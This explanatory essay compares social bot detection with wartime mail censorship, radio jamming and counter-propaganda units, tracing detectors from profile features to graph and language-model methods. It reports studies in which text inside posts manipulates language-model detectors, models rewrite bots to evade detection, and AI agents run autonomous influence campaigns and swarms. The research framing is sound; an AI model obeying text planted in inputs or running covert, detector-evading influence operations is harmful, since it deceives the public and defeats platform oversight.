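# Social bot detection compared with mail censorship, radio jamming and counter-propaganda units

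## Screeners, senders and arms races

Social bot detection means finding social media accounts that pass as people but are run wholly or partly by software. Computer scientists have published on it since 2010. Long before that, states opened mail in wartime, monitored or jammed foreign broadcasts, and set up offices to expose hostile propaganda. People on the other side learned to work around these measures. How useful this history is for understanding bots and AI-written text depends on what the practices have in common.

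During the Second World War, examiners in Britain's Postal and Telegraph Censorship department received letters in bundles of twelve and decided whether to send each one on or hand it to a senior censor (Irving, 2024, *Censorship*). In August 2026, the safety team at X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy, according to DiResta (2026, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*).

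The examiner and the safety team are both screeners, meaning that they inspect messages or accounts to stop, alter, watch or answer them. A sender is anyone who tries to get a message past a screener to an audience. A screening regime is the people, rules, powers and tools that a screener works with over a given period. Britain's wartime regime had thousands of readers, a 1938 rulebook that staff nicknamed "The Bible", a legal power to detain mail under warrant, and card indexes. X's regime includes its safety staff, an authenticity policy and its ownership of the network.

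### What a screener can inspect and what it can do

A screener can look at the route a message takes, at its content, or at the sender and the sender's behaviour. British censors did all three. They controlled the route by taking mail as it crossed the border, including letters that were only passing through Britain between two other countries. A place that messages must pass through, and where a screener can inspect them, is called a chokepoint. The censors examined content by reading the mail. From 1940 they also had watch lists of names whose messages they picked out for inspection. By Irving's count, these held 1,681 names in April 1941.

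A similar division developed around online deception. François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) distinguished manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, and observed that different groups focused on each. American public debate centred on who was a Russian troll, technology companies policed behaviour, and governments went after content. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* added distribution, which is another name for the route. Governments preferred to focus on content because anyone can read a post, whereas only the platform can see login patterns, device information and hidden links among accounts. Facebook could therefore remove 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019 and say it was acting on their behaviour, regardless of what they had posted.

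Behaviour is also useful for detection because people can lie about who they are and what they want, but their actions remain visible. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, call those actions "non-falsifiable" and find that most methods for detecting coordination start from them. The term "non-falsifiable" is a little too strong. A sender cannot pretend that a post never happened, but chooses when and how often to post, and may change both after learning what draws attention.

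After finding something, the screener can block or alter it, watch the sender, or answer in public. British censors cut offending passages, reworded telegrams and "condemned" whole letters. They also used letters for surveillance, passing some to the security services and, from December 1939, compiling regular reports on public opinion. Platforms usually block through takedowns, which remove accounts or posts. A takedown makes it harder to keep watching the sender, who can now tell that the operation has been noticed. Blocking is easier to combine with a public answer. In October 2026, OpenAI disrupted a Russian and an Iranian operation and then published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes how they had used false-front journalists and a think tank.

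### Four things that go by the name of bot

People use "bot" loosely for an automated account, a fake account run by hand, a group of coordinated accounts, and sometimes a machine-written post that a real person publishes. These categories overlap, but a method that detects one can miss the others entirely.

A social bot, strictly defined, is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly and that passes as a person. This definition excludes most of the "bots" in the popular claim that bots create more than half of all web traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found that these were mostly search-engine crawlers and similar programs, which do not interact with people. It is harder to say where automation begins, and whether someone who schedules a day's posts in advance is partly a bot. A BBC account may publish headlines automatically with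 only occasional human oversight, though it does not pretend to be a person. During the British general election of 2017, some people volunteered their real profiles for automated campaigning. Researchers call such mixtures cyborgs, and Gorwa and Guilbeault could find no agreed threshold for them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends abandoning the threshold, measuring a campaign's properties by degree, and asking how people and software divide the work and the decisions.

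A sockpuppet is a fake account that a person runs under an invented identity. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who wrote under fabricated profiles, and British and American journalists often called them Russian bots even though they were people. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government surveillance, so Mannocci and colleagues class their activity as inauthentic but harmless. A screener who enforces a rule against false identities will catch these participants along with the paid bloggers.

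A coordinated network consists of accounts, automated or human-run, that act together while hiding that they do. One person with a fake account deceives people without coordinating with anyone, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists may coordinate under their own names. Other cases are harder to classify. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which left an embarrassing number of empty seats. The teenagers misled the rally's organisers, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. Software does not settle such cases either. The 2025 paper reports good results in detecting coordination but only limited ones in telling authentic coordination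 from inauthentic.

Real people also post AI-written text. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Anthropic's model Claude to churn out articles. Only the drafting was automated. Cases that depend on consent are harder to classify. In a dispute over a San Francisco Bay Area rule to phase out gas water heaters, an AI software company sent at least 85 comments opposing the rule in the names of real people, and the San Francisco Chronicle found ten who said they had not authorised them, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, traces oil-company money to a group that opposed the rule. If a resident agreed to a letter, it is hard to call it fake merely because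 software wrote and sent it. Without that agreement, the letter is an impersonation, but the wording may not reveal this.

Researchers once searched for machine-written posts mainly by looking for bot-like authors, according to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). The paper cites a study that ran a text detector over 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-generated, but did not identify who posted them. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports, citing US officials and security researchers, that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts. These campaigns were crude, but they combined automation, coordination and machine-written text.

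### Secrets going out, persuasion coming in

Wartime censors mainly looked for outgoing secrets and spies reporting home, while bot detection is used to find incoming persuasion. The comparison depends on this distinction. Under British regulations, censors had to stop anything about military operations, troop movements, shipping, arms production or the location of industrial sites, whether the writer meant to help the enemy or was careless.

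Mail censorship and social bot detection have different standards for success. A single letter can give an enemy a convoy's sailing date, so a censor who stops ninety-nine letters in a hundred may still have failed. Propaganda on social media, by contrast, needs an audience to persuade anyone. DiResta reports that before the 2022 US midterm elections, six networks that Twitter connected to China and Iran produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. People may read a tweet without liking it, but a screener who missed most of those tweets would probably have let through very little effective propaganda.

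A spy hides a message from everyone except the recipient, who is in on the deception, whereas a propagandist has to show the message to the people it targets and hides its source instead. Those people often have every right to read it. A public reply can therefore counter propaganda, but not the leak of a ship's sailing date.

The British rules partly covered persuasion too, since censors could also stop anything that might "adversely affect British or Allied morale". Other systems of control were aimed mainly at persuasion. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio by transmitting noise on the broadcasters' frequencies so that listeners could not follow the programmes. The US Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad, and American law required agents of foreign powers to register. Broadcast monitors listened to what hostile stations told their audiences. Counter-propaganda units,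 official bodies that track hostile propaganda, exposed or answered it in public. These efforts are closer to bot detection in purpose than mail censorship is, but mail censorship is more similar in its daily work, which is searching an enormous flow of mostly innocent messages for the few that matter. Its lessons about searching should therefore carry over better than its lessons about effect.

### What counts as an arms race

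In an arms race, each side changes its method because the other side changed its own. A letter that slips past the censor by a trick is a single evasion. If the censor then starts testing for the trick, and the sender switches to another because of the test, the two are in an arms race. A common response is displacement, in which senders move to another route, format or carrier when a screener covers the one they were using.

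Mannocci and colleagues attribute changes in long-running campaigns to new goals, developments in technology and platforms, or better countermeasures. Only responses to countermeasures belong to an arms race. Language models make text easier for everyone to produce, and propagandists would surely have adopted them even if no detector had ever existed. Changes in censorship, likewise, are not always responses to senders. Between 1914 and 1918, Britain extended its censorship from mail for enemy countries to almost all mail entering or leaving the British Isles. This was a countermove if officials were trying to catch letters that senders had rerouted through neutral countries, but otherwise it was just the growth of a wartime bureaucracy.

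There is decent evidence of a real arms race over bots, though less than the common use of the phrase suggests. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a 2020 review, describes a detector built between 2011 and 2013 to catch the more credible accounts then appearing. It later failed on the bots that spread from 2016 onward. The review attributes the change to developers' countermeasures but calls the example anecdotal, and the detector's failure alone doesn't show why developers changed their bots. Senders' behaviour right after a known takedown would be stronger evidence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests one sign to look for, a shift in the division of labour after a platform enforces its rules.

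Four measures serve to score a race.

Estimates of how much gets through depend on what researchers count. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* counts surviving accounts, and reports that platforms removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured conversation instead, as they explain in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They followed 11 stories that a Russian campaign had invented about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. Each story included a word, such as Cartier, that almost nobody had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, so they could measure its spread by the share of posts on X containing both. On average, a story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy in the following week. Posts that mocked or debunked a story would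 also count, so the figure measures attention rather than belief.

The cost ratio is what the screener spends to stop a message divided by what the sender spends to get one through. Fake followers have sold for as little as $12 per 1,000, or 1.2 cents each. If a platform removes 60% of them, the buyer has paid 3 cents for each one that remains, compared with about 1.26 cents if it removes 5%. A platform that spends 30 cents on each removal would have a cost ratio of 10 at the 60% removal rate and nearly 24 at the 5% rate.

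Each side's adaptation time runs from the appearance of the other's new method to a working response. Bot researchers have mostly started work on a new detector only after noticing accounts that the old ones missed, so senders can operate freely while the researchers design, build and deploy it.

Harm to innocent senders is the measure screeners have least reason to publish. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Twitter once removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism, apparently through an automatic process after hostile users had flagged it. Screeners can nearly always let less unwanted material through by accepting more of this harm, so a score on either measure alone means little.

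The base rate is the share of all items that are of the kind the screener seeks. Precision is the share of flagged items that are of that kind. A false positive is an innocent item or account that the screener flags. In late 1944, for example, a telegram from London to Basel seemed to contain a coded message about a German town, but it turned out that a censor had reworded it and accidentally arranged the vowels in a mathematical pattern.

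### Timeline

- 1914–1918: Britain extends censorship to private letters, and in time to almost all mail that crosses its borders.
- 1938: Britain issues its Regulations for Censorship. The US Congress passes the Foreign Agents Registration Act.
- 1939–1945: Britain's Postal and Telegraph Censorship operates throughout the war, with offices across the empire and in Allied countries.
- By 1949: Soviet transmitters are jamming the Russian-language broadcasts of the BBC and the Voice of America.
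- 1965: The US Supreme Court strikes down the law under which the Post Office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.
- 1981: The US government sets up the Active Measures Working Group to expose Soviet disinformation.
- 2010: The first paper on detecting automated accounts in social networks appears in January. In the same year a small group of such accounts smears a candidate in a Massachusetts special election.
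- July 2018: Facebook introduces the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior".
- August 2026: X discloses the 200,000-account bot farm, its first public takedown in years.
- September 2026: The New York Times reports on influence campaigns in which AI agents handle every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating the posts.

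## Social bots and their detectors since 2010

When the first paper on detecting automated accounts in social networks appeared in January 2010, most bots were easy to recognise. They had few followers and posted little, or posted the same message repeatedly. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) traces the first automation on social media to link farming, for which spammers used tools that created accounts in bulk. Since 2010, researchers have several times changed what they measure, and developers have kept changing their bots.

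### Simple spam accounts and profile features

Early detectors classified one account at a time. Researchers collected accounts, labelled each as a bot or a person, and described it with numbers called features, such as how many followers it had and how often it posted. A machine-learning program then found the combination of features that best separated the two groups and used it to classify new accounts. Learning from labelled examples in this way is called supervised learning.

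The approach worked well on simple accounts. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* describes a detector for fake followers, the accounts sold in bulk to make a customer look popular, that needed only 19 features, all requiring little computation. Fake followers don't have to write anything or talk to anyone, so their makers had put little effort into disguising them. Botometer, a general-purpose detector from Indiana University that first appeared in 2014 as BotOrNot?, used more than 1,200 features covering an account's profile, connections, wording, mood and timing, but this breadth came with lower accuracy. Anyone could run it on any account until Twitter closed free access to its data in 2023, and since then it has offered only archived scores. The US military's research agency, DARPA, sponsored several of the leading groups, and in 2015 it held a contest to find bots in anti-vaccination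 campaigns on Twitter, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022).

Developers responded with bots that had more followers and repeated themselves less. When detectors began to analyse wording, operators mixed genuine material into their bots' posts. Building a bot also became easier. In 2016 the code-sharing site GitHub held more than 4,000 public projects for running Twitter bots, and by 2018 researchers had found more than 40,000 public bot projects.

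### Stolen photographs and human-like timing

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, describe a new kind of bot they found during a mayoral election in Rome. One of the losing candidates had hired a marketing firm, which promoted the campaign with almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and dozens of people tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate posted something, all of them reposted it within minutes. The researchers called these accounts social spambots. They found two more groups, one of 3,457 accounts promoting a phone app for hiring artists and one of 464 advertising products on Amazon.

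To see whether Twitter could find such accounts, the team left them alone for years and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended. It had suspended fewer than 5% of the bots in the first two groups and none in the third. By comparison, it had suspended 73.5% of 3,351 fake followers that the researchers had bought in 2013 and 99 of 100 accounts that posted scam links, but only 8.6% of another 1,000 ordinary spam bots from 2009.

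*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* reports that platforms removed 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones. Pooling the three older groups gives almost exactly 60%, but 2,462 of the 2,647 suspensions were of fake followers. Without them, the rate for older bots falls to 17%. Newer bots still survived better, but much of the apparent change comes from comparing them with fake followers, which hardly did anything.

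The team also paid 247 people from 42 countries to classify 4,428 accounts. Three people judged each account, and the majority decided. The majority was right about 91% of the older bots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the new bots. The study's design probably widened this gap. Participants had to answer at least 70% of a set of test questions correctly, and those questions used older bots and genuine accounts, so the test selected people who could recognise older bots. Participants could still distinguish the new bots somewhat, since they called 24% of them bots, compared with about 8% of the genuine accounts.

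### Detecting groups by shared behaviour

Each Rome account that reposted the candidate looked like a keen supporter, but the fact that hundreds of them did it together revealed that they were bots. From 2012 onward, several research teams independently began to look for this kind of similarity instead of judging accounts one by one.

*Social Fingerprinting* (2017), by the same team as the Rome study, describes a method called digital DNA. A program writes each account's history as a string of letters, one for each action. If O stands for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, an account that posts, reposts twice and then replies becomes ORRP. The program then finds the longest run of letters that a set of accounts shares. People's habits vary, so a large group normally shares only short runs. A long shared run suggests that one operator controls the accounts. The method ignores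 photographs and biographies, so improving them doesn't help the operator avoid detection.

Cresci and colleagues compared this method with others on two test sets, each mixing one group of new bots with an equal number of genuine accounts. The table gives the share of bots each method found.

| Method | What it examines | Rome campaign bots | Amazon spam bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | One account at a time | 8% | 51% |
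| Classifier built in 2011–2013 for evolving bots | One account at a time | 17% | 41% |
| BotOrNot? | One account at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Clustering of similar accounts | Groups | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | Groups | 97% | 86% |

BotOrNot? found nearly all the Amazon bots, so some social spambots could still be detected by examining accounts individually. The Rome bots are stronger evidence for analysing accounts in groups, but the comparison was not entirely neutral. The researchers labelled the new bots by looking for similarities between accounts, which is close to what digital DNA measures. The clustering method at first put every account into a single cluster and worked only after the team replaced part of it. Half the accounts in each test belonged to one botnet, a set of bots under common control, whereas a platform has to find such a set among millions of unrelated accounts.

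Some group methods can't identify individual bots. Cresci and colleagues tried one that compares the joining dates and follower counts of a crowd, such as everyone who reposted a politician, with those of a normal crowd. It can show that someone has padded the crowd with bots, but another method then has to work out which accounts to remove.

Much of the field nevertheless moved to group detection. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* classifies 236 detectors published since 2010 and finds that in 2018, new group detectors outnumbered new single-account ones for the first time. Facebook and Twitter began to emphasise coordinated behaviour in the same year, about five years after researchers introduced the first group detectors.

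### Graph neural networks

Researchers also wanted to use the connections between accounts. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines. Each point can represent an account and each line a link, such as one account following another. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into an answer through a series of adjustable calculations. Training adjusts these calculations until the answers match known examples. A graph neural network produces answers for every account at once, and each account's numbers depend on those of the accounts linked to it.

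It begins with a list of numbers for each account, which may describe its profile and posts. In each round, it calculates a new list for every account:

new list = f(A × the account's old list + B × the average of its neighbours' old lists)

Here A and B are tables of weights that the network learns from labelled accounts, and f is a simple fixed function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. After the last round, the network converts each account's list into a probability that the account is a bot.

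Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 represents how bot-like an account looks, both weights are one half, and f changes nothing. An account with a convincing profile starts at 0.2. Its four neighbours start at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8. After one round, the account moves to 0.5. In the second round, accounts two links away also affect it, because its neighbours' numbers already reflect their own neighbours. BotRGCN, a detector that later studies often use for comparison, has separate weights for different kinds of link, since following a suspicious account means something different from being followed by one.

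A convincing profile is no longer enough for a bot to evade detection, because detectors also examine the accounts it is connected to. But operators choose whom their bots follow, and some began adjusting those links to mislead detectors. Detectors can also mistake real people for bots if many bots connect to them.

### Accounts written by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed the work of both bot makers and bot detectors. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested them as detectors and as tools for disguising bots, using two collections of labelled Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. For the detector, they trained ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled examples, had separate versions judge an account's profile, posts and connections, and took a majority vote.

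They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of all bots that the detector flags. For precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a detector scores well only if both are high. The new detector scored 0.915 on TwiBot-20, up from 0.891 for the best earlier detector. On TwiBot-22 the score rose from 0.726 to 0.792, the 9.1% improvement reported in the paper. But the new detector still correctly classified only 77% of the accounts in TwiBot-22, compared with 90% in TwiBot-20.

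The researchers then had language models rework the bots' posts and connections. In the worst case, BotRGCN's F1 fell from 0.766 to 0.539. That is a relative loss of 29.6%, though *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number as an evasion rate, which would mean the share of bots that escaped detection. Averaged over all the kinds of change, accuracy fell by 7.7% for BotRGCN, 10.9% for another existing detector and 2.3% for the new one built on ChatGPT. The reworked accounts also made the ChatGPT-based detector's stated confidence less reliable, which matters if a platform uses it to decide which cases a person should review.

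These tests used accounts from 2022 or earlier, because X had ended the access academics had used to collect data. Later researchers used two datasets that include bots whose posts are written by language models. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 such bots found on Twitter and 1,140 human accounts. BotSim-24 contains 1,906 bots and 1,000 human accounts, and draws on a simulation in which language models controlled the bots over many rounds of interaction.

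Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, used both datasets to test a detector that combines an account's profile, the sequence of its actions, and scores from programs that estimate whether a machine wrote its posts. It correctly classified 98.46% of the accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.50% in BotSim-24. Most older methods did far worse on BotSim-24. One version of BotRGCN fell from 97% on Fox8-23 to 66%, and LMBot, which itself uses a language model, fell from 90% to 49%. But CACL, a graph method published in 2024, nearly matched the new detector with 98% and 97%, so some older methods can evidently still find these bots.

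Using language models as detectors also gives senders something new to attack. A model has to read an account's posts to judge them, and text in those posts may change how it carries out the task. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested such attacks, along with rewritten posts, on 2,000 accounts from TwiBot-20, half of them bots. The attacks cut detection accuracy by up to 48%. A defence that combined several language models was still about 86% accurate under attack.

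The defence wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine accounts, a rate that Orenstein and Birman call low. That might be tolerable for choosing which accounts to examine further, but a platform that suspended every flagged account would lose a large part of its real users. The study also used small models, of seven or eight billion parameters each, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. The accounts date from 2020 or before, and rewriting their posts with a model imitates a modern bot's style without reproducing how it behaves over months.

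### How well people spot bots

Reading a post closely is not much help in detecting a bot. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies and reports that people's accuracy at telling machine-written text from human writing is often close to chance. An account offers more clues than a single text, including whom it follows and how it reacts to others.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people could use those clues. The data came from an experiment on DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter. The organisers recruited 225 Americans and asked them to spend at least half an hour a day on the platform for five days; 86 took an active part. Another 80 accounts were bots, divided among four campaigns for causes such as a wealth tax. Software that had learned by trial and error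 controlled each campaign's bots. In training, it was rewarded for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalised when a detector suspended one of its accounts.

At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected. Over five days, nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Of the accounts reported exactly once, 47% were bots. This rose to 86% for accounts reported four times, though there were only seven of those. The researchers got the best results from people by giving more weight to those who had judged accurately, which produced a precision of 67% and a recall of 51%. A platform could use this method only if it already knew whether accounts were bots in enough cases to grade the people reporting them.

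Participants didn't improve over the five days, perhaps because nobody told them whether their answers were right. People aged 35 or over did better than younger ones, and native English speakers did much better than others, possibly because they knew more about the American policies under discussion. The researchers also report that people without a master's degree did far better than those with one, but only 14 participants lacked the degree, so this result needs to be replicated.

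People and programs tended to find different bots, so combining them is attractive. After the researchers trained the programs on part of the experiment's data, the most accurate combination of programs classified 77.7% of accounts correctly. Adding people's reports raised this to 79.5%. The gain is small, but platforms already collect such reports.

### Why laboratory accuracy is a poor guide

Many published detectors are right more than 90% of the time, yet bots remain common. This is partly because the labels used to train and test detectors can be wrong. Researchers rarely know for certain who runs an account, so they ask people to judge, and the Rome study showed how often people miss a convincing bot. A detector trained on such labels learns to make the same mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels counts those mistakes as correct answers. The labels also go out of date. Orenstein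 and Birman's study of August 2026 and the 2024 study by Feng and colleagues both relied on TwiBot-20.

A dataset can also be too easy. Wang and colleagues removed parts of TRACE-Bot's data to see how much each contributed. With profile information alone, accuracy stayed at 98.46% on Fox8-23 and rose from 97.50% to 99.00% on BotSim-24. Posts alone gave 79.50% on BotSim-24, and actions alone gave 55.00%. The high scores therefore mainly reflect differences between the bot and human profiles in these datasets, and are weak evidence of whether the detector can recognise an account from what a language model writes or does.

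One possible reason is that the bots and the people came from different sources. The people in Fox8-23 come from collections that other researchers published between 2017 and 2019, while its bots are several years newer. TRACE-Bot's profile features include each account's creation date. A program could do well by separating old accounts from recent ones, which would be useless on a platform where real people join every day. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by leaving out the date or by using people and bots that joined in the same months.

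Even good labels and a fair dataset describe only the bots that existed when researchers collected the data. Bots change, and their makers try to evade detection, but most machine-learning methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones and that nobody is trying to fool the program. Since 2018, some researchers have tried to anticipate new bots by inventing ones that could defeat a detector and then strengthening the detector against them. This helps only if the invented bots resemble those that senders later make.

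A better test uses accounts from a later period or another platform. The Rome study included such a test, since the classifier from 2011–2013 had learned from spam bots dating from about 2009. The classifier found 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon ones. In a harsher test, La Gatta and colleagues trained each of two detectors on three standard Twitter datasets and ran them on DartPost without further training. The detectors were right between 39% and 56% of the time. Labelling every account a bot, as one of them did, gives 51% accuracy.

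DartPost differs from Twitter in its users and layout as well as its bots, so the experiment can't show which difference made the detectors perform worse. Training on some of DartPost's own accounts helped a great deal, raising one detector's F1 from 0.559 to 0.723. That detector could find many of these bots once it had labelled examples from the same campaigns, but a platform doesn't have those examples when a campaign begins.

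### What takedown counts measure

Platforms usually report their results as a number of accounts. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used AI to post automatic replies. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform's core value was "providing an authentic pulse on humanity", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The bot farm that X disclosed in August had 200,000 accounts, and in October X removed 13,000 accounts before the US midterm elections.

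The August figure is about 15 times the October one, but X didn't necessarily stop 15 times as much political persuasion in August, because the accounts had different purposes and presumably different audiences. Facebook's takedown in the Philippines was far smaller, but a single popular page can reach more people than thousands of bots without followers.

A count also leaves out how many accounts the platform missed. If X had 50,000 AI reply accounts in July, it removed most of them, but if it had a million, it missed 96%. A rising count may mean the platform has become better at finding bots, or that it has more bots to find. The count also includes any real people the platform removed by mistake.

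Removing accounts may not cost the sender much either. At $12 per 1,000, the price of the cheapest fake followers, replacing 42,000 accounts would cost $504. Accounts that can write plausible replies presumably cost more, but a takedown hurts the sender only if replacing the accounts is expensive or slow.

Researchers could learn more by taking a known sample of bots and counting how many survive, as Cresci and colleagues did, or by measuring how quickly removed accounts return. X came closer to this in July, when it posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes the updates as a look at how the spam evolved and how X countered it. But only X could see the underlying data, and it chose what to publish.

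### The argument over AI swarms

Group detection relies on bots resembling one another. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and co-authors argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that this resemblance may disappear. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Such agents could join a community, talk differently to each member, and give the impression that many people had independently reached the same opinion.

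Parts of this already exist. On DartPost, software ran four sets of 20 accounts, choosing when to post, whom to follow and when to activate a reserve account. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns reported in September 2026 also relied on AI agents. Xiong and colleagues argue that the contest favours the sender, who can produce new variations and test them against a platform's defences with little effort, while the platform has to verify what it finds and avoid punishing real users.

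There is less evidence that swarms persuade anyone. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns were crude, and most tweets from the networks linked to those countries before the 2022 midterms received no likes. Those networks were not AI swarms, but a swarm also needs an audience. Better writing may help it find one, but doesn't supply followers who trust the account. Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary bots matter. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites some studies that found bots were central to spreading disinformation and others that found they had no significant role.

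The technical disagreement is about whether a swarm can hide its coordination and still be useful to its owner. Cresci and colleagues argued in 2017 that a large enough group will always leave traces, however convincing each bot is, because its members share a goal. If they all support one candidate, that support has to show somewhere in their activity. Schroeder and co-authors could reply that thousands of real supporters share that goal, and that agents which vary their timing, wording and contacts would be hard to tell from them.

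Results on BotSim-24 don't settle the claim. UnDBot, which looks for groups without using labelled examples, classified nearly every account as a bot and was right half the time. CACL, which also uses the links between accounts but learns from labels, was right 97% of the time, but profiles alone were enough to separate bots from people in that dataset. The detectors that La Gatta and colleagues ran on DartPost judged each account separately, so their poor scores don't show whether a group method would have detected that four programs controlled the 80 bots. Running a group method on the DartPost records would test the claim directly.

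## Control of the route: wartime mail and online platforms

Searching for traces of coordination works only if operators leave some. Screeners can instead watch a place that every operator has to use, as wartime censors did when they intercepted mail at the border. Someone has to open every fake account, however convincing, on the platform's sign-up page, and a campaign that writes its posts with ChatGPT has to send its requests to OpenAI.

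### When a route is unavoidable

Senders can get around most chokepoints. A determined correspondent, for example, can usually find a traveller to carry a letter. A chokepoint is still effective if avoiding it is more trouble than it is worth to the sender.

Suppose that getting a message through is worth v to the sender, that the screener stops a share p of such messages, and that the way round costs d more than the ordinary route in money, delay and trouble. If nobody inspects the other route, a sender gains by taking it when

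p × v > d

If a message is worth $100 and the screener stops one in ten, an unscreened route is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $10 extra. Most family letters aren't worth that much trouble, so ordinary people stay on the screened route, while the senders the screener most wants to catch have the most reason to leave it. Stricter screening raises the chance of being stopped and gives more senders a reason to leave.

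Governments can also deter people from bypassing a chokepoint by punishing those who do. *The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972), a history of the US Office of Censorship, gives the wartime penalty for evading censorship as ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. A chokepoint fails when it becomes easy to bypass, for instance because of a new kind of transport, or when the screener loses control of the place itself, and Britain had both problems in 1940.

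### How British examiners handled a letter

British censorship examiners received a sample of the mail in bundles of twelve letters. Irving uses the department's staff handbook to describe the next steps. The examiner checked the address, opened the envelope with a paper knife, looked for hidden writing and read the letter. Harmless letters were sent on. A letter containing anything of security or intelligence value went to a Duty Assistant Censor, who decided whether it broke the Regulations for Censorship and whether cutting a passage would make it safe. In more serious cases, the censor could condemn the letter or pass it to the security services.

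This procedure reserved senior staff for the few letters that needed them. But examiners read only a sample of the mail, so a letter could pass through the chokepoint unread.

In the First World War, Britain extended its censorship from mail for enemy countries to almost all mail crossing its borders, so people could no longer avoid the censors by sending letters through neutral countries. The censors also occasionally opened letters sent within the United Kingdom. In the Second World War they made more frequent "snap checks" of domestic mail, and from 1942 amended regulations let them examine more of it. Their network of offices abroad eventually extended into occupied territory. Edwin Herbert, who directed the service, believed it gave the Allies "world-wide control of communication".

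The censors stamped every letter that passed through the system. When they refused to deliver one, they returned it with a slip explaining why. Irving attributes this openness to concern for personal liberty. Newspapers were meant for the public, but opening private letters intruded on millions of mostly innocent people, and the officials in charge believed those people should know. Officials also told censors to condemn letters only in serious circumstances.

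Openness had a cost for the screener, since a stamp also told a hostile correspondent that the censors were reading that route.

### A million letters a day, or a week

The United States began postal censorship within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Other's Mail*, a postal history, dates the orders to 11 and 12 December 1941 and says censorship had to begin within 48 hours. On 19 December President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and gave its director power over international communications in "his absolute discretion", according to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. The director was Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press, who thought that only people who disliked censorship should be censors. The Office had 14,462 employees at its height in February 1943. Its postal censors, many of them teachers, housewives and bankers,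 started work after little more than a week of training.

Accounts of how much mail the censors opened differ by a factor of about seven. SOFREP's *The War Department's Military Intelligence Division (MID) Censorship School* says staff were reading a million pieces of civilian mail a week in March 1942, and PBS gives the same weekly figure for that year. The competing figure, a million a day, goes back to the Office of Censorship's own report, which McDaniel cites, but the report gives it as the number of letters that passed through the postal stations. McDaniel adds that the censors obviously didn't read them all.

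The staffing figures support this interpretation. The postal stations needed just over 10,000 employees at their peak. To read a million letters a day, each employee would have had to read about 100, or one every five minutes of an eight-hour shift, leaving nobody to sort the mail or supervise. The daily and weekly figures are therefore compatible. If both applied at the same time, the censors read roughly one letter in seven, but the weekly figure comes from early 1942 and the daily one may describe a later period.

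The evidence for Britain is more limited. Periscope Film's *Private Snafu WWII Cartoon Censored*, a film archive's catalogue entry, gives a figure of about 10,000 staff but cites no source.

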